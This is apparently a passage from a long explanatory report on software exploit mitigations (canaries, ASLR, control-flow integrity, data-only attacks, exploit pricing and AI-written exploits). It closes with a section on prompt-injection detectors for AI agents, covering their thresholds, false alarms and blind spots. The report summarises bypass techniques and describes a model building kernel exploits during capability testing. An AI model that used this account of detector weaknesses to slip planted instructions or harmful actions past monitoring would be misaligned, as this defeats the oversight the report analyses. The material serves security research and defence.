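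A delay after each crash would help less. Bittau and colleagues calculated that with a 30-second pause, an optimized version of their attack on nginx would still finish in about eight hours.

### Why developers kept them

Operating system makers kept canaries and ASLR despite these failures. OpenBSD adopted ASLR in 2003, Linux in 2005 and Windows in 2007, the last two after the 216-second result. A canary adds a few instructions, and most of the processing for ASLR happens once, when a program loads. Shacham and colleagues listed ASLR's main drawback as extra complexity, since randomized programs are harder to debug.

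The repairs were also fairly easy. When 16 bits proved too few, designers could use more without changing the principle. A server whose secret has leaked can generate a new one. Guessing also leaves traces. Bittau and colleagues admit that their attack is noisy and that nginx logs each crash.

In October 2026, two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell put ASLR to a large public test. They affected PHP, the language behind a large share of websites. OpenNET's *Для уязвимостей PHP2Shell анонсирован первый эксплоит, обходящий рандомизацию адресов* (2026) reports that exploits that could run an attacker's code on real systems had been held back because the memory layout was hard to work out. By 23 October, hundreds of attempted exploits were available online, but the security company VulnCheck judged that only a handful worked and just one could get around ASLR.

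By then, VulnCheck had built its own exploit, which relied on addresses leaked through PHP's error messages and worked on 64-bit systems with PHP's default settings. Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, wrote on the same day that nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was already recording millions of attempts, but OpenNET thought these probably only checked whether a server ran a vulnerable version of PHP.

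ASLR seems to have given administrators some time to install the fix while many people were trying to exploit the flaws. Such delays may be getting shorter. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had, on its own, written Linux exploits that got around kernel address randomization, and VulnCheck warned that attackers could use AI to recreate its PHP technique. Administrators who could not update immediately could guard against this particular leak in the meantime by turning off the display of error messages.

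## Control-flow integrity and attacks that leave control flow intact

ASLR and stack canaries fail once an attacker learns the secret number each relies on. CFI needs no secret because it checks jumps against a list of permitted destinations. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a useful piece of code is, they can't send the program there unless the list allows it.

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed this defense in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005) and built a version for Windows. They assumed an attacker who could change any of the program's data at any time, which is more than many flaws allow. They proved, for a simplified model of a processor, that even this attacker could not force a jump outside the list.

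### Labels and checks

Most jumps have a fixed destination written into the program's code, which the attacker cannot change. CFI checks the jumps whose destinations the program works out as it runs, mainly function returns and calls through function pointers (stored addresses of functions).

Before the program runs, an analysis tool works out where each of these jumps could go in normal use. The tool that Abadi and colleagues used needed no source code, and its list was generous. A call through a pointer could go to any function whose address the program used as a value anywhere. A second step rewrites the program:

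1. It puts a label, which is just a number, at every permitted destination. Destinations that the same jumps can reach share a label.
2. Before each jump that needs checking, it adds instructions that compare the label at the destination with the expected one.
3. If the labels match, the program jumps. If they differ, it shuts down.

Suppose a program sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It uses the same sorting function for both, and passes it a pointer to either a "less than" or a "greater than" function. Both comparison functions carry the label 17, and the sorting function checks for that label before it calls either. The program shuts down if an attacker changes the pointer to the middle of some other function, but the check passes if the attacker swaps one comparison function for the other, because both have the same label.

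The checks also depend on DEP. Without it, an attacker could inject code that begins with the right label. The program's own code must be read-only too, or the attacker could overwrite the checks.

Abadi and colleagues ran 18 test attacks against programs protected by CFI, and all failed. They also examined well-known attacks by hand and concluded that CFI would have stopped most of them. The exceptions were the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks, which used a misread web address or other text to make a program launch a command shell without making any jump that CFI forbids.

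### Shadow stacks

A fixed list of allowed destinations works poorly for returns. Hundreds of places in a program may call the same function, so the list has to include all of them, although only one is correct for any given call.

A shadow stack protects return addresses by keeping a second copy of each one in memory that the attacker cannot change. When a function ends, the program either returns to the address in the protected copy or compares the two copies and stops if they differ.

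The labels alone slowed standard test programs by 16% on average and by 45% at worst. With a shadow stack, the average slowdown was 21%. Both averages are more than developers usually accept, and some later designs left out the shadow stack to run faster.

Abadi and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect processor makers to support CFI soon. Intel has since built a shadow stack into its processors, along with a check that allows calls through pointers to land only at the starts of functions. *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) rates Intel's shadow stack, combined with a more precise check called FineIBT, as one of the strongest forms of CFI in use.

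### Coarse lists

Precise lists faced other obstacles besides speed. *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) explains that the analysis often needed source code or debugging information, which commercial software rarely included. A list that missed a legitimate destination would also crash a working program.

Designers therefore merged labels. With only two, a call through a pointer can go to any function on the list, and a return can go to any instruction that follows a call. Abadi and colleagues had suggested this option, arguing that even one or two labels would give significant protection because they rule out the jumps into the middle of functions that some attacks need.

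The coarse versions did well on one common measure, blocking more than 98% of the places to which an attacker could otherwise send the program. Göktaş and colleagues found that the remaining 2% was enough for an attack. They adapted an Internet Explorer 8 exploit that had won a hacking contest in 2012 so that it obeyed the rules of CCFIR, the strictest of the three CFI designs they studied. The adapted exploit worked on Windows 7 with DEP and ASLR turned on. They also found the necessary code fragments in Firefox, Acrobat Reader and Microsoft Office.

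In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) examined five coarse defenses, including version 4.1 of EMET, a Microsoft tool that adds protections to Windows programs. Some of the five looked for suspicious behavior as well as forbidden jumps. kBouncer, for example, inspected the last 16 jumps whenever a program called certain Windows functions, and raised an alarm if it found eight short code fragments in a row. Even with the strictest rules from all five combined, one common system library contained enough usable code for arbitrary computation. The researchers also adapted existing exploits for Adobe Reader and the media player mPlayer to get past the defenses.

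The share of an attacker's options that a defense removes is a poor guide to its strength, because the attacker picks the best of what is left. In *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), Carlini, Barresi and colleagues applied a coarse list of allowed destinations to a test program of a few dozen lines and the libraries it loaded. The list cut the possible destinations from 1,850,580 to 19,611, and the usable code fragments from 128,929 to 1,462. The researchers needed only five fragments to run any code they liked.

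Göktaş and colleagues accepted that coarse CFI had made attacks harder, but argued that it did not stop skilled attackers, as its designers had hoped it would.

### The strictest possible list

The bypasses of 2014 did not show whether CFI itself was weak or only its coarse versions. Carlini and colleagues tested the strictest fixed list of allowed jumps that would still let a program work. Such a list permits a jump only if the program makes that jump in some normal run. They knew of no way to build this list, so they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurred in normal use.

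They studied known flaws in six programs: the web servers nginx and Apache, the file-sharing client smbclient, the network analyzer Wireshark, the PDF viewer Xpdf and the database MySQL. They asked whether each flaw still gave an attacker control over the program's memory, and what the attacker could do with that control.

| Program | Flaw gives control of memory under CFI | Attacker with that control can run arbitrary code, no shadow stack | Same, with shadow stack |
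|---|---|---|---|
| nginx | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf | Not tested | Yes | No |
| MySQL | Not tested | Yes | No |

"No" in the last column means that the researchers found no way to do it. They report powerful attacks in five of six cases, but for Xpdf and MySQL they could not reproduce the public exploits and assumed that an attacker could gain control of memory. CFI made the flaw in Apache useless to an attacker, although a different flaw that gave control of memory would still have been dangerous.

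The shadow stack changed the outcome in three programs, including nginx. The main nginx process can start other programs, but the processes that handle visitors' requests never do. The researchers believed that, with a shadow stack, no permitted sequence of jumps led from one of these request-handling processes to the function that starts programs. An attacker could still read the server's memory and files.

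CFI gave smbclient almost no protection. The program carries out a user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can do anything there that the user could, without making any jump that CFI forbids. How much CFI helps therefore depends on how much the program is normally allowed to do. In this respect, an agent with access to someone's email and files is more like smbclient than nginx.

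### Data-only attacks

In a data-only attack, the attacker leaves every jump address alone and changes other values that the program relies on. Suppose a file server stores the logged-in user's ID in memory. The server briefly uses administrator rights, then reads the stored ID to switch back to that user's rights. If an attacker has replaced the ID with the administrator's, the server keeps its administrator rights. CFI does not detect the attack because the server has followed its normal path.

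Researchers had known for years about attacks that leave control flow intact, but thought they could only change or steal a few values. *Automatic Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2015) presented the first systematic way to construct them automatically. *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) examined whether an attacker could perform arbitrary computation while every jump stayed legal.

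They searched nine widely used programs and found 7,518 short pieces of normal program activity that could do something useful for an attacker, such as copying or adding values. They also found 5,052 loops that might be able to chain such pieces together. The numbers shrink at each step from raw material to working attack:

- Eight of the nine programs contained pieces for every basic operation that general computation needs.
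- In four, an attacker starting from one particular known flaw could reach all of these operations and a loop to chain them.
- In two, Wireshark and the file server ProFTPD, the researchers confirmed that arbitrary computation was possible.
- They built complete attacks on one, ProFTPD.

All three attacks worked with DEP and ASLR turned on. The first stole the server's private encryption key. ASLR hid the key's location, but the attack made the server follow its own stored addresses to the key, so no address had to leak to the attackers. The second used more than 700 exchanges with the server to turn it into a remotely controlled bot. The third removed the write protection from the program's code. CFI depends on that protection, so the attackers could then run their own code.

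The study proves that a program can do harm even when every jump it makes is legal. It is weaker evidence that such attacks are easy, because the researchers built the three exploits partly by hand, using intuition as a guide.

Defenses against data-only attacks exist, but they are slow. Hu, Shinde and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 116% for a system that enforces memory safety, and a slowdown of 44% to 103% for one that checks which instructions last wrote each piece of data.

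### A gap between two sound defenses

Each of these bypasses exploited an assumption made by a defense's designers. Jacobs and colleagues built a model to find such assumptions systematically. It represents an exploit as a path through a graph. The points are things an attacker can do or know, such as writing to memory or knowing where a library is. The lines are steps from one capability to another, and some steps require several capabilities at once. A defense removes some steps or denies the attacker some knowledge.

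The test starts with only the attacker's input and the program's ordinary memory:

1. Add every capability that the attacker can gain through a remaining step, given the capabilities already in the set.
2. Repeat until nothing new can be added.
3. If the set now includes an attacker's goal, such as running arbitrary code, the defense has left a route open.

The researchers entered 40 defenses into this model and used it to examine programs written partly in C and partly in Rust, a newer language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Developers often move old C programs to Rust piece by piece. The C code had FineIBT and Intel's shadow stack. Using the model, the researchers found no way to hijack the jumps of either part on its own, but they found one when the parts ran together.

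Under CFI, C code can still corrupt a function pointer, but a check catches the bad address before the code jumps to it. Rust code has no such check because it cannot corrupt the pointer. In a program that combines the two, the C part can corrupt a pointer that the Rust part then uses, and neither protection applies. The model's result confirms an attack that other researchers had already demonstrated. Rust's developers have since acknowledged that Rust code needs to support CFI too.

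Stronger protection for the C code does not necessarily close the gap. In the model, 55 minimal combinations of memory-safety defenses blocked every attacker goal in C alone, but only four of them remained safe alongside Rust. Those four prevent bad pointers from arising, while the others include defenses that catch a bad pointer only when the C code uses it.

The researchers also removed DEP and read-only code from the model to represent today's graphics processors, which lack both. All the defenses against hijacked jumps then failed because an attacker could overwrite the program's code.

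The model covers only known techniques and assumes that nothing separates the C and Rust parts in memory. It also treats each step as either open or closed, so it does not distinguish a coarse CFI list from a strict one or measure how much work a step takes. It can show that a route exists, but not what D would be for an attacker who takes it. Developers who stack several defenses around an agent could still usefully check, as the model does, whether one layer relies on something that another does not guarantee.

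### What CFI still prevents

Strict CFI with a shadow stack prevents return-oriented programming in its usual form. Attackers can no longer chain fragments from the middle of functions, so they have to use whole functions that the program could legitimately call, or its data. Carlini and colleagues concluded that this forces attackers to tailor each attack to a particular program. CFI therefore raises D for every new program an attacker targets. It may do little to R, since an attack tailored to one version of a program could work on other copies of that version.

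*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that existing compiler and runtime protections can keep most bugs from giving an attacker full control, even though the bugs still corrupt memory. Getting developers to use these protections is a separate problem. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) studied CFI in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and found that developers had no guidance on applying it to real software.

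It is less clear how much data-only attacks reduce this benefit in practice. Hu, Shinde and colleagues noted in 2016 that real attackers had already taken over browsers by changing only a few bytes of data. A 2021 survey, *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks*, concluded that defenders had not adequately addressed the threat. But browsers are easier to attack this way because they already contain interpreters that run untrusted scripts. In other programs, an attacker may have to find and combine many small operations, as Hu and Shinde's team did with ProFTPD. As long as that search remains slow, CFI makes attacks harder even though attackers can get around it. Much of that added difficulty could disappear if software can automate the search.

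## Whether the four mitigations made exploits more expensive

By 2013, real exploits had defeated every memory protection in wide use, according to the survey by Szekeres and colleagues. The survey listed six recent exploits that got past both DEP and ASLR by leaking an address and then reusing existing code. They targeted flaws in Firefox, Internet Explorer, Adobe Flash and other programs. Canaries did not stop them, because none overwrote a return address.

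These exploits show that attackers could succeed, but not how much work it took. Attackers rarely reveal their costs. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016), a presentation of Microsoft's strategy, listed the unknown cost to attackers as one of the problems with the company's earlier approach. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it has more than one explanation.

### Why developers chose partial defenses

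Szekeres and colleagues compared how much each defense slowed programs with whether developers had adopted it. The slowdowns come from different tests on different computers, so they are only rough estimates.

| Defense | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In wide use by 2013 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEP | 0% | 0% | Yes | Reuse of existing code |
| ASLR, as usually deployed | 0% | 0% | Yes | Leaked addresses |
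| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes | Writes that skip the canary |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Corrupted function pointers |
| ASLR for the whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | No | Leaked addresses |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | No | Some memory errors go undetected |
| Complete memory safety | 116% | 300% | No | None listed |

Compatibility was also an obstacle. Write Integrity Testing limits which data each instruction can change and stops most attacks, including many that leave control flow intact. But it raised false alarms when a protected program used an unmodified library. A false alarm shuts down a working program, which no software maker can accept. DEP, ASLR and canaries worked with most existing software and barely slowed programs down, so developers could justify them even if each stopped only some attacks.

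### Microsoft's exploitation figures

Weston counted the flaws Microsoft fixed each year that would let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. He then counted those that attackers were known to have exploited within 30 days of the patch.

| Year of patch | Flaws fixed | Known to be exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 111 | 18 | 16% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7% |
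| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

By 2019 the share had fallen to 2–3%, according to BornCity's *Microsoft analysis* (2019). Weston credited Microsoft's investment in mitigations for the decline, but its apparent size depends on the starting year. The number of exploited flaws fell by 70% from 2010 to 2015 but was the same in 2015 as in 2007. The share fell from 2007 to 2015 only because Microsoft fixed almost four times as many flaws. An attacker who needs one way into Windows still needs only one when more flaws are found, so the share probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations.

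Microsoft's *When Vulnerabilities are Exploited* breaks down a similar decline by when the first exploit appeared. It covers only flaws that let a remote attacker run code. Attackers exploited 70 of these in 2010 and 20 in 2013. Flaws first exploited after Microsoft released a patch fell from 53 to 7, which accounts for nearly all the decline. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, fell only from 17 to 13.

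Mitigations should make both kinds of attack harder. The uneven decline fits another explanation from Microsoft, that customers were installing updates faster and leaving fewer targets for late exploits. Mitigations could also have caused it by making exploits too expensive for ordinary criminals but not for the better-funded groups that use zero-days. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

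A later Microsoft study comes closer to isolating the mitigations' effect, because it compares the same exploits on different versions of Windows. Matt Miller, one of the two engineers behind the attacker's subtraction formula, examined attacks from 2015 to 2019 that used Windows zero-days. Duo Security's *Being on the Latest Windows Version Can Thwart Zero Days* (2019) reports that only about 40% worked against the newest version at the time. Miller attributed this largely to the mitigations added in each release. But these attacks were static, at least with respect to the newest version. Attackers whose targets ran older versions had no reason to adapt their exploits, so the 40% figure doesn't show how long adapting them would have taken.

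Attackers almost entirely gave up on one type of flaw, stack corruption. In a news report carried by Vulners, Miller said that Microsoft had not seen a single stack-corruption exploit in 2014, and he credited both safer development practices and mitigations. Attackers had moved on to other memory errors that stack canaries do not detect, especially use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

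### Zero-day counts

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's annual review, counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for several years, above its level before 2021. If mitigations had made exploits much more expensive, one might expect the total to have fallen.

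However, the total is a poor measure of that cost because it covers all kinds of software flaws, and only about 35% of those in 2025 involved memory corruption. It also leaves out undetected or undisclosed attacks. A year earlier, Google had reported totals of 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025), and it has since raised both.

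Google also counts flaws rather than attacks, so making a target harder to attack can raise the count. If a new mitigation forces attackers to combine three flaws where one used to be enough, a single attack adds three to the total. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason the number of mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025.

Attackers' choice of targets is more informative. Browsers, which developers have hardened heavily, accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a marked drop from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the hardening works, although they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Business software and equipment accounted for a record 48%. About half of those flaws were in security and networking products, many of which cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal an attack. Attackers could exploit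 some of the flaws by injecting commands, which gives them reliable control without memory corruption.

Criminals had made a similar move by 2019. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* describes a talk in which Miller said criminals were relying more on phishing, fake technical support and booby-trapped documents. Mitigations seem to have made browsers and Windows more expensive to attack, but some of the attackers they deterred found cheaper targets. Hardening a system can therefore benefit its owner much more than it benefits computer users as a whole.

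### Longer chains and exploit prices

The exploits provide more direct evidence. Weston broke down a 2003 attack on Internet Explorer into four steps, from triggering a stack overflow to running the attacker's code. His outline of a typical later browser exploit has eight. The attacker now also has to find where a library is, piece together existing code from it, and usually escape the browser's sandbox, which limits what a compromised browser can do to the rest of the computer. The first two additions are needed because of ASLR and DEP. The sandbox is a separate defense, so the four mitigations don't account for the whole increase.

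*Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (Miller, 2019) described the same change as a move from easily exploited stack overflows to "complex-and-expensive chains of multiple exploits". DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain discovered in 2026, uses six flaws, according to *DarkSword Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2026). A longer chain also takes more work to maintain, because a patch for one flaw may disable the whole attack.

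Prices seem to support the same conclusion. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, published in 2025, puts the cost of the exploit chains used in commercial iPhone spyware at "millions of dollars". Weston estimated that a working exploit was worth ten times as much as the flaw alone, which suggests that most of the value lay in turning the flaw into an exploit, the work mitigations are meant to make harder. Neither source provides sales data to support its figure.

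Brokers who buy exploits publish price lists, but these are offers, and few sales become public. The broker Zerodium advertised up to $1 million for an iPhone chain in 2015 and up to $2 million in early 2019. Later that year it cut its offer for one type of iPhone chain from $1.5 million to $1 million, saying there were too many on the market. Prices depend on how many buyers and sellers there are as well as on how hard an exploit is to build, so a government willing to pay more can raise the price without any change in the defenses.

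### Testing Memory Integrity Enforcement

Apple built Memory Integrity Enforcement to make spyware far more expensive to develop. The iPhone 17 and iPhone Air use it to protect the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes. The system gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and the processor allows only requests with the matching tag. If a program overflows into a neighboring piece of memory, the tags don't match and the program shuts down. The system also keeps different types of data apart, which makes it harder for an attacker to get useful data into the right place.

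Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild known spyware chains to work on protected devices, using newer flaws where the old ones no longer helped, but could not restore any of the chains. The few memory errors that remained usable were too unreliable to build on, and when one step of a chain broke, most of its other components often became useless.

This adaptive test was much more demanding than running old exploits unchanged. It is good evidence that the first development cost, D, rose for this kind of attack. But Apple was testing its own product, and it published no estimate of how many hours or dollars the protection adds.

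In May 2026, the security company Calif announced the first public exploit for the macOS kernel that worked with the protection turned on. A researcher found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. The team included Dion Blazakis, who had shown in 2010 how attackers could misuse JIT compilers, so an ordinary attacker would need longer.

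The exploit gives full control of a Mac to someone who can already run programs on it. A spyware maker would also need a way onto the device, so the result does not refute Apple's claim about complete exploit chains. But it does mean that a few experts and a capable model could, with the right flaws, beat an important part of a defense that Apple had spent five years building.

### Secondhand exploits

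The high cost of developing an exploit protects fewer people once other attackers get it. Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, first appeared in targeted attacks by a customer of a surveillance company. A suspected Russian espionage group then used it on Ukrainian websites, and a Chinese criminal group later used it in broad attacks to make money, as Security Affairs' *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* recounts.

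Nobody has explained publicly how the kit passed between them. The mobile security company iVerify called its use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026). Months earlier, Apple had written that no widespread malware attack on iPhones had ever succeeded. Several groups also used DarkSword, and a version leaked online a week after researchers identified it.

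In both cases, mitigations had probably made the original chain expensive to build. For later users, D was only the price of a copy, which is zero if the copy leaked, plus the cost of any changes they made. R, the cost of attacking each further device, was low enough for mass attacks. Updates eventually limited the damage. Coruna worked on iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 but failed against the latest release.

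### Exploits written by AI

AI could reduce the cost of the first exploit too. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview in May. All the tests used known flaws or past attacks.

ExploitBench tested AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs the scripts on web pages. Each model received a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and had to write an exploit. V8's own sandbox was on, and the scoring software repeated the more advanced attacks with different random memory layouts, so an exploit that relied on one fixed address would fail. Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same software and instructions, although one did for two flaws with custom software.

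ExploitGym was broader, with 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. Mythos Preview had two hours for each and exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had turned the security mitigations off for these runs, so the score measures how well the model exploits unprotected software. Testing the same flaws with mitigations on and off, which ExploitGym allows, would show directly how much the mitigations slow the model down.

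Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It also argued that Mythos Preview's ExploitGym score is better than it looks, because only 60–70% of the flaws let an attacker run code at all, so the model succeeded with roughly a quarter of the feasible ones.

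Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

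How much these abilities weaken a mitigation depends on how it makes attacks harder. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's researchers expect protections that only make an attack slow and tedious to fail against a machine that never gets tired. They expect protections that block an attack outright to hold.

Some of the protection from the four mitigations doesn't weaken when the attacker is a model. DEP stops injected code however patient the attacker is, and a model has to make as many blind guesses at a 40-bit secret as a person would. But most known bypasses depend on a search, whether for a leaked address, reusable code or data worth corrupting. A model that searches cheaply reduces the part of D that comes from searching. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would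 be widely available within six to twelve months.

### Fewer bugs to exploit

In August 2026, ten years after presenting Microsoft's mitigations, David Weston told a security conference that AI was helping attackers find and exploit flaws faster than ever. He argued that the most efficient response was to build safer software in the first place, CIO Dive reported. If the programming language prevents a bug, attackers can't exploit it, even with new techniques that might defeat a mitigation.

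By Miller's count, memory errors made up about 70% of the security flaws Microsoft fixed over twelve years. In *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), Microsoft asked what would happen if developers could prevent a whole class of flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or by checking each access as it happens.

Android's developers have applied this approach widely, writing much of their new code in Rust while leaving most of the old code alone. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019. In November 2025, Google's Jeff Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* that their share had fallen below 20% for the first time. He estimated 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's Rust code, compared with about 1,000 per million lines of its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single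 flaw in about five million lines, so it could change a lot, but even a hundred such flaws would leave Rust's rate far below that of C and C++.

Machine-checked proofs can go further for properties that developers can state exactly. A programmer writes down what the code must never do, and a small checking program confirms every step of the proof that the code never does it. Writing these proofs has been too slow for most software. The proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

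A proof also covers only the specified property and conditions. For example, a proof that rules out memory errors for inputs up to a certain size does not rule them out for larger inputs.

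## How injection detectors and instruction-hierarchy training work

Agent developers have no programming language that rules out planted instructions the way Rust prevents most memory errors. Two of their main defenses try to recognize or resist these instructions. An injection detector judges whether a text or an action is hostile. Instruction-hierarchy training changes the agent's model so that it prioritizes instructions from more trusted sources.

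### Where a detector sits

A detector can check the text that enters a system, the text a tool returns, or the action the agent is about to take. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the simplest arrangement, in which a detector in front of the model checks each text once and either blocks it or passes it on unchanged. This detector has no access to earlier texts or the model's response.

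Planted instructions usually reach an agent through tool output. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two detectors for the company's coding agent, one that checks tool output and one that checks actions. The first scans web pages, files and other tool output before the agent reads them. If a passage looks like a hijacking attempt, the detector adds a warning and leaves the passage in place.

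The second detector is itself a language model and checks potentially harmful actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool output or the agent's explanations, so instructions planted in a file never reach it. If a file has led the agent to upload passwords to an outside address, the detector receives only the upload call, which doesn't match anything the user requested. But withholding the other text also removes useful context. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, the detector can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

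### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

A filter with fixed rules searches for known patterns, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. It is fast, and developers can see exactly why it flagged a text. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules of an open-source detector on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that contained open commands to override the model's instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler attacks without such wording.

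A trained classifier learns from labeled examples and can catch reworded attacks that no rule lists. But it may also learn to associate certain words with attacks and flag harmless texts that contain them. One detector in Shire and Kim's tests had an F1 score above 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, on texts like its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The same detector wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless, security-related texts from public sources.

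Shire and Kim chose these texts for their difficulty, so the false-alarm rate of one third does not represent everyday use. When they added tricky harmless examples to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on the texts written for the test, but many remained on the texts from public sources.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a text counts as hostile. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless texts at its default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1% reduced the share of attacks caught to 12.8%.

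Anthropic's action detector makes the same trade in two stages. A quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from just 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted. Hijacked agents may behave differently, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss the effects of a planted instruction.

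A detector may rank texts well and still have no usable threshold for blocking attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore measures ranking separately from decisions to allow or block. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

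Shire and Kim trained three detectors, and none had a threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the difficult public texts. When they retrained one detector from different random starting points, its best threshold on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a developer can't simply reuse the old threshold after retraining.

### One hostile text in 10,000

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent service reads a million texts, 100 of them hostile, and its detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. It would flag 95 hostile texts and 9,999 harmless ones, so only 0.94% of its alarms would be correct.

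In general, if h is the share of texts that are hostile, t the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, then

share of alarms that are right = h × t / (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different rates of attack.

| Hostile texts | Alarms that are right | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
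| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 105 |

Tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than an agent would normally meet. One test set in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) has 432 tool outputs with planted instructions and 585 without. On that mix, almost 99% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be correct. The study therefore also reports how many attacks each detector catches when false alarms are limited to 1%.

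When one text in 10,000 is an attack, catching more attacks hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts would be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. For half its alarms to be right, a detector that caught about 95% of attacks could wrongly flag only about one harmless text in 10,500. For nine in ten to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000.

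Confirming that a detector meets such a limit takes a lot of data. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its threshold on 100 harmless queries so that false alarms stay at or below 1%. That is enough to compare detectors, but not to distinguish a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would have to run about 30,000 harmless texts without a false alarm.

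The rate of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. If an attacker floods one person's inbox, the attacker's messages could make up a large part of what that person's agent reads, and the detector's alarms would be correct much more often.

### What developers do with an alarm

The false-alarm rate developers can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If the detector blocks a text completely, the user may lose an email or a search result they needed. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a blocked action and usually finds another way to do the task. The system stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic says this makes a false-alarm rate of 0.4% acceptable. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a task with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of ending early.

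People stop paying attention when a system asks them about every alarm. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows by default.

Developers can also trust any text that gets a low score from the detector. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) warns that an attack with a low score then gets through labeled as safe. Used this way, a detector could make an agent less safe if the detector replaces other checks.

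A program with a stack canary can shut down at every mismatch without human review, because nothing overwrites the canary when the program works correctly. Most of an injection detector's alarms, however, may be false, so developers often have to settle for a warning or a retry.

### Long documents and long tasks

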